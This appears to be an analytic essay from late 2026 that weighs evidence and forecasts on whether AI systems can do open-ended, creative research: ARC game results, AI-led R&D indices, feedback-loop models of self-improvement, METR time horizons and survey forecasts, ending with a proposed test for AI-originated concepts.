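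Scaffolding alone did not close the gap, however. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same context features and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. Under the same conditions on the standard harness, the newer model scored eight times as high as the older one. That improvement came from the model itself, but OpenAI has not said how much was due to extra compute and how much to better training.

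### What the record supports

ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected efficiency to be one of the abilities that separated people from machines. It thought an AI might solve a game but would need far more moves than a person. With the context features, however, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do next. Astra did better than the transformer that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity, because Astra worked out the rules and could use them to reach a goal.

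But people wrote the rules of those games, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games' fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Astra had to discover what counted as winning, which is closer to finding a problem than anything the earlier versions required. Still, every game had a goal to discover, whereas a scientist may spend years on a question that turns out to have no interesting answer.

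A table like the one above can include only gaps that someone has found a way to score, and a score gives developers something to improve. The ARC record is therefore good evidence that measurable gaps close quickly once developers work on them, but weak evidence about abilities that nobody knows how to measure, such as choosing a fruitful question. The record also gives some support to those who said new ideas were needed, since refinement loops and better context management were ideas as well as uses of compute.

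### How much of AI research does AI do?

People came up with those ideas. If AI systems could do AI research themselves, they might find the next missing ingredient, and many more of them than human researchers could look for it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own progress, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. No area had reached AL5.

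Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. Rating errors probably don't explain all of such a large rise, but the exact share means little. On this scale, finding the problem and deciding what work it needs are AL5 tasks, so even a score of 100% at AL4 would leave them to people.

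In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines in *Research acceleration* (2026) as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher days. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked, though this measures running time rather than useful output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

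Speeding up one part of the work also moves the bottleneck to another part. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### A research question without an answer key

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of deciding which experiments are worth running.

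They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike what it received before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, additional processors for experiments and full access to the web. Since the papers were not public, the agent couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

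The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to those the human researchers had started with, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

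AI reviewers had told the agents about many of these faults. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use the judgements as rewards in training. The researchers can't yet tell whether this is true, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

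The sample was only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a different harness, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions, so the failures probably weren't caused by one particular model or harness. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5, which, like Astra, is newer than the models in the study. For now, the study is the most direct evidence on whether an agent can find something new when nobody has told it how to measure success, and it counts against the idea that engineering skill is enough.

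### When progress feeds on itself

People who hope AI will find the ingredients that scaling lacks often rely on a feedback loop. If better software lets a model do the same work with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If those copies do AI research, research effort doubles. The extra effort leads to further improvements, which allow more copies.

Whether this accelerates progress depends on *r*, the number of doublings of software efficiency that each doubling of research effort produces. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each new doubling of efficiency to take the same time as the last.

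If *r* is 2, effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.4, to keep the pace steady. The loop doubles effort, so the next doubling takes about 70% as long. If *r* is 0.5, effort must grow by a factor of 2², or 4, but the loop still only doubles it, so the next doubling takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months, that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that twice the effort gives twice the pace.

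| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| All four | 15 years | 4 years | 2.6 years |

Progress speeds up by itself above the threshold of 1 and slows below it unless people add more chips or researchers. If the pattern in the last column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible in practice, so something would have to weaken the loop first.

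Limited compute for experiments could reduce the gains from adding AI researchers. Economists cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product. If the compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only about 1.4. The threshold for acceleration then rises from *r* = 1 to *r* = 2, so *r* = 2 gives only steady progress. More efficient software may let some experiments use less compute, which would bring the threshold back down, but researchers have not yet measured how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

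*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay between a gain in a model's ability and the resulting gain in research. Developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build the next one, so even a strong feedback loop may take a long time to have a visible effect.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop the assumption that AI does all the research. They use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

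*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1

Here *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

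They estimate the actual figure at 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. The left side of the condition then comes to about 0.6, so by this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

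The true figure could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point.

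The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when post-training is included. If research inputs still grew threefold, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below their 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

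An average over 18 months can also hide a recent rise. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 17%, just over the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation suggests that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself up to mid-2026, but the margin is small enough that better data could change that conclusion.

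Ramez Naam reached a similar view of the present in a September 2026 post that asked where the "intelligence explosion" was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In a paper published that month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others tentatively extrapolate that within about two years AI will automate research projects that take people months. These positions are compatible, because a loop that is too weak today could strengthen as models improve. Pachocki takes the possibility seriously enough to have called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

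### Would a faster loop find what is missing?

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce a more creative scientist. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work needs, and the loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could become very good at making training cheaper, where a computer can score every attempt, while its judgement about which scientific questions matter hardly improves.

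The loop can also run out of easy improvements. Amdahl's formula applies to costs as well as time, so if AI can improve only one of two equally expensive training steps, it can't cut the total cost by more than half. Some improvements may also help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of this, in which ability stalls for lack of training compute, however many algorithms the agents discover.

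An AI system working on a narrow task could still discover something broadly useful. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates its weights while in use. Such an algorithm would provide the continual learning that many researchers think AI is missing. Benchmarks for learning over a series of related tasks already exist, so an agent could score its attempts.

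Some evidence suggests that models are also getting better at choosing what to try. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and picking the next step in an existing project is easier than starting a new one. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had already thought of an ambitious idea and only had to pursue it, but they abandoned it after a few hours. An agent that searched for a continual learning method in the same way might test a promising one once on a small model, get a poor result and move on.

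## What do the forecasts say, and how have earlier ones fared?

Forecasts of when AI will match human researchers range from 2027 to about 2050, and some researchers think today's methods will never get there. The dates differ partly because forecasters define success differently. For problems whose solutions a computer can easily check, most forecasts of the past decade predicted success too late, sometimes by more than 20 years. Very few of them covered whether AI would come up with new concepts.

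Early forecasters were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The closest early success came in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra posed in the 1930s. Unlike Simon and Newell, later forecasters had trends to extend, but each of their methods relies on an assumption that is easy to miss.

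### Matching the brain

The oldest method compares computers with the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina because engineers knew roughly how much computing it takes to detect edges and movement in an image. He estimated that the retina's work takes about a billion operations a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so in 1998 he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. For memory he allowed one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. He expected cheap machines to have that much speed and memory in the 2020s. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ operations a second, and predicted human-level AI by 2029.

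Moravec was nearly right about speed. In 2022 a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,000 could do almost 10¹⁴ operations a second. He was wrong about memory, which he expected to grow as fast as speed. An H100, a far more expensive chip, holds only 80 gigabytes, so it would take 1,250 of them to hold 100 terabytes.

The method assumes that software soon follows hardware. Moravec assumed this because AI programs had usually improved when researchers got faster machines, and progress in language models has largely fit this pattern. But a count of operations doesn't show which abilities will arrive first. It also covers only the computation needed to run a brain, not to train one.

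### Estimating the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that training cost in 2020. At the low end, a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for its first billion seconds, about 32 years, does 10²⁴ in all. At the high end, repeating the whole of animal evolution would take about 10⁴¹. Several estimates in between used this calculation:

training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

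The middle term matters most for science. A model that gets feedback only after a year of work needs about 30 million times as much work per lesson as one that gets feedback after a second.

Cotra spread her probability over these estimates and assumed that chips would get cheaper, companies would spend more and algorithms would improve. She estimated a 50% chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040, partly because she thought automating research would be enough to transform the world that much.

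She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later measured a halving time of about eight months. The largest known training run has used about 500 times the compute she estimated for a human lifetime without producing an adult's full range of abilities, so the lowest estimate was too low.

Her method assumes that enough compute will produce the ability, given a suitable way to train for it. That is reasonable for proving theorems. But it may take decades to find out whether a research question was fruitful, and in that case her method gives an enormous estimate of the compute needed, unless models can learn to judge questions from quicker tasks.

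Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In November 2026 she said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). "Naively" here means extending the recent trend in the speed of AI research, so the argument no longer relies much on the brain.

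### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's own measure has become the most widely used basis for forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks which the model completes half the time. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks, then ran models on the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve. One way to write the curve is

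chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, meaning the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.86, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as *h*, about the ratio METR first found.

The horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on which years and tasks are included.

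| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, METR's first paper | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| Since 2023, METR's update of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024, METR's update of January 2026 | 89 days | 17× |
| METR's update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10× |

These differences change the forecasts substantially. Going from a 40-hour task to a 2,000-hour task, about a year of work, takes 5.6 doublings. That would take about 16 months if the task length doubles every 89 days, or more than three years if it doubles every seven months.

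In May 2026 METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tests had too few tasks of that length. By the formula above, a model with a 16-hour horizon finishes an 8-hour task 64% of the time, and a model with a 32-hour horizon finishes it 77% of the time. If the test has only ten 8-hour tasks, one lucky success raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, which can almost double a model's estimated horizon.

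*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with tasks that take people much longer. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the time horizon would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. In November the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, the rate the post had given, but the forecast also covers 2027.

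Extending this trend to scientific creativity assumes that longer tasks require more creativity. Copying out a dictionary takes months but needs no ideas, and Einstein's first insight into gravity came to him in a moment. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), the forecasters who rely most on this measure, say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would let AI replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would.

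### Test tasks and real work

A model's horizon also depends on how easily a computer can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on easy-to-check software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, and possibly over 100 times. Its author had expected a factor of 4. For ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the post estimates horizons a third to a half as long as METR's.

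Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is far larger. In company data, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure in the agents' favour. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. But METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would shrink the gap to a factor of 3 or 4.

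AI agents are also improving quickly at real work. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. They still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

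METR's November update tested judgement directly. Models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is closer to choosing a research question than anything in the original tests, so the design result matters most for scientific creativity.

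### What AI researchers predicted

Surveys ask people for dates directly. AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the answers can be compared over time (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Each person gives several points on a probability curve, and the organisers combine the curves. The table gives the years by which researchers as a group thought there was an even chance that AI could do each thing.

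| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list | about 2049 | before 2034 | hard to score |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | about 2059 | about 2045 | done |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | not asked | about 2050 | done |
| Explore a virtual world and write down the equations that govern it | about 2031 | about 2035 | partly done |

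The forecast dates for mathematics were far too late. AI disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances three years after the 2023 survey, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, a few months later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which tracks the views of computer scientists, economists and technologists, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, but the Navier–Stokes solution came within a year of the report.

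A second case followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked on the Euler equations, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof are correct (Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He therefore gave more direction than OpenAI says its staff did on Navier–Stokes, but the result still meets any reasonable reading of "substantially assist".

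The other two milestones are less clear. A novel's sales depend on publicity, and an author who used a model may not admit it. The virtual-world milestone is the most similar to discovering a law of nature. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but nobody asked it for differential equations. The transformer that learned Newtonian forces did so only after people redesigned its inputs, and people had to extract the law from it.

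Relying on surveys means assuming that people who build AI can predict it and have thought consistently about the question. The 2023 answers cast doubt on both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an even chance by 2047 that unaided machines will outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous year's forecast. The date for automating every occupation was 2116, although a machine that is better at every task could do every job. Individual answers vary even more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a table from a 2019 survey in which only two people answered the question about proving theorems. One expected it within 3.5 years and the other within 40, and the paper gives the median as 21.8.

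### FrontierMath and the expert panel

Forecasts for tests have often gone out of date even faster. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch released the set in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a later version with 43 problems. The scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, a perfect solver might have scored as low as 58% on the old version, which is still far above 5%, so nearly all of the rise must be real.

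The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. For example, its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the institute asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests, and 3 from the public. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was already about 4 hours by Naam's account.

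The experts expected models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the one-fifth ratio still holds, Astra's working week implies that models had already reached about eight hours by November 2026. That figure is inferred from a different set of tasks, so it needs to be checked by direct measurement.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress, even on checkable work. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research recalls thinking it possible that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but it took about half a year longer. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, but METR's estimate turned out much higher.

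Short-range accuracy also does little to settle when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The two groups can expect similar benchmark scores next year and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

### The revisions of November 2026

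Several forecasters brought their dates forward after 5 November, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The earlier estimate of the feedback loop needed better data like this, but a doubled pace doesn't by itself show that the loop can sustain itself.

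The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, responded within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They reached similar dates by several methods.

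| What they extended or modelled | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| The recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four methods draw on much the same information about a few companies. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the central estimate. METR warns that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain. In polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR regards these polls as very weak evidence.

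Other researchers question how much AI contributed to the speed-up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

The forecasters have had to make large corrections before. According to a comment thread at Second Thoughts about an earlier scoring of *AI 2027*, the speed-up from AI had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. By METR's new figures, actual progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Either progress accelerated very suddenly or one of the two measurements was badly wrong.

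Research taste is the weakest part of the new forecast. The group's model treats it as a single number that improves with compute, and in its median case AI already matched a median researcher in September 2026. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned their best ideas within hours. The newest unreleased models may do better, though no public evidence shows it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, a blogger who takes the risks very seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That estimate seems more defensible than treating 2027 as the default.

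### The current spread

The main forecasts concern different achievements, so their dates can't be compared directly.

| Source | What it describes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces all of an AI company's researchers | 2027 |
| OpenAI, as a target | an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | the first general AI system | October 2032 |
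| AI researchers, 2023 survey | machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters | AGI | 2047 |
| Expert panel | AGI | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of many volunteers. The expert panel and the superforecasters used a demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI has to reach that level in even the slowest occupation, so it could transform mathematics in 2027 and still not meet the definition for decades. The panel's year also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. A forecaster who held both views would put the overall 50% date later than 2050.

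Most sceptics decline to give a date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, so in his view extending their trends can't show when AI will reach it. His claim concerns intelligence in general, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute it, but they show that it wasn't a good guide to what language models could achieve in mathematics. Toby Ord, who doubts that reinforcement learning has many easy gains left, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. METR saw no evidence of a major slowdown over the next 12 months, though it said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Events in 2027 should be a good test of Ord's view.

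### A question about new concepts

A forecasting question needs a clear rule for deciding who was right, and that rule is much easier to write for tasks whose results are easy to check. Those are also the tasks on which developers can train models. Both Metaculus questions use such tasks. The easier one requires a high score on a school mathematics exam, success at an old video game and similar feats, and the harder one includes assembling a model car. A system could pass every part without having a new idea. Among the AI Impacts milestones, only the virtual-world question comes close to testing for new ideas.

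Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, approach the problem from the other side. They propose conditions that a machine would have to meet to generate a revolutionary theory, and a working definition of when people can understand a mathematical theory. A forecasting question needs something similar, since nobody can build on a concept that nobody understands. It might ask whether, before 2035, an AI system will introduce a concept that meets four conditions:

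- Its developer publishes the full prompts and records, and specialists find the concept in none of them and in no earlier publication.
- No person had given the system the question that the concept answers.
- Within five years, at least 20 research groups with no link to the developer use the concept in published work.
- At least one of those groups uses it to settle a question outside the problem it was invented for.

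The second condition separates posing a problem from solving one, and the last two use a record of the idea's use instead of a judgement of its worth. The number 20 is arbitrary, but the organisers could choose a better one by applying the same rule to a random sample of working scientists. Most would probably fail it in any given five years, so the fair comparison is between the pass rates of AI systems and people per thousand research attempts. A much higher threshold, such as a new field with its own textbooks, would test for historic breakthroughs.

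The drawback is the wait, because a concept from 2034 might not meet the conditions until 2039. Hassabis's Einstein test avoids this by using past ideas whose worth is already established, but its models must be trained only on material from before the cut-off. In a quicker version, specialists could choose between research questions from AI systems and from their own colleagues without knowing the source. Groups would then spend a year on the specialists' preferred questions and some chosen at random, and a second panel would judge what they had learned. Forecasters could have a first answer within about two years.
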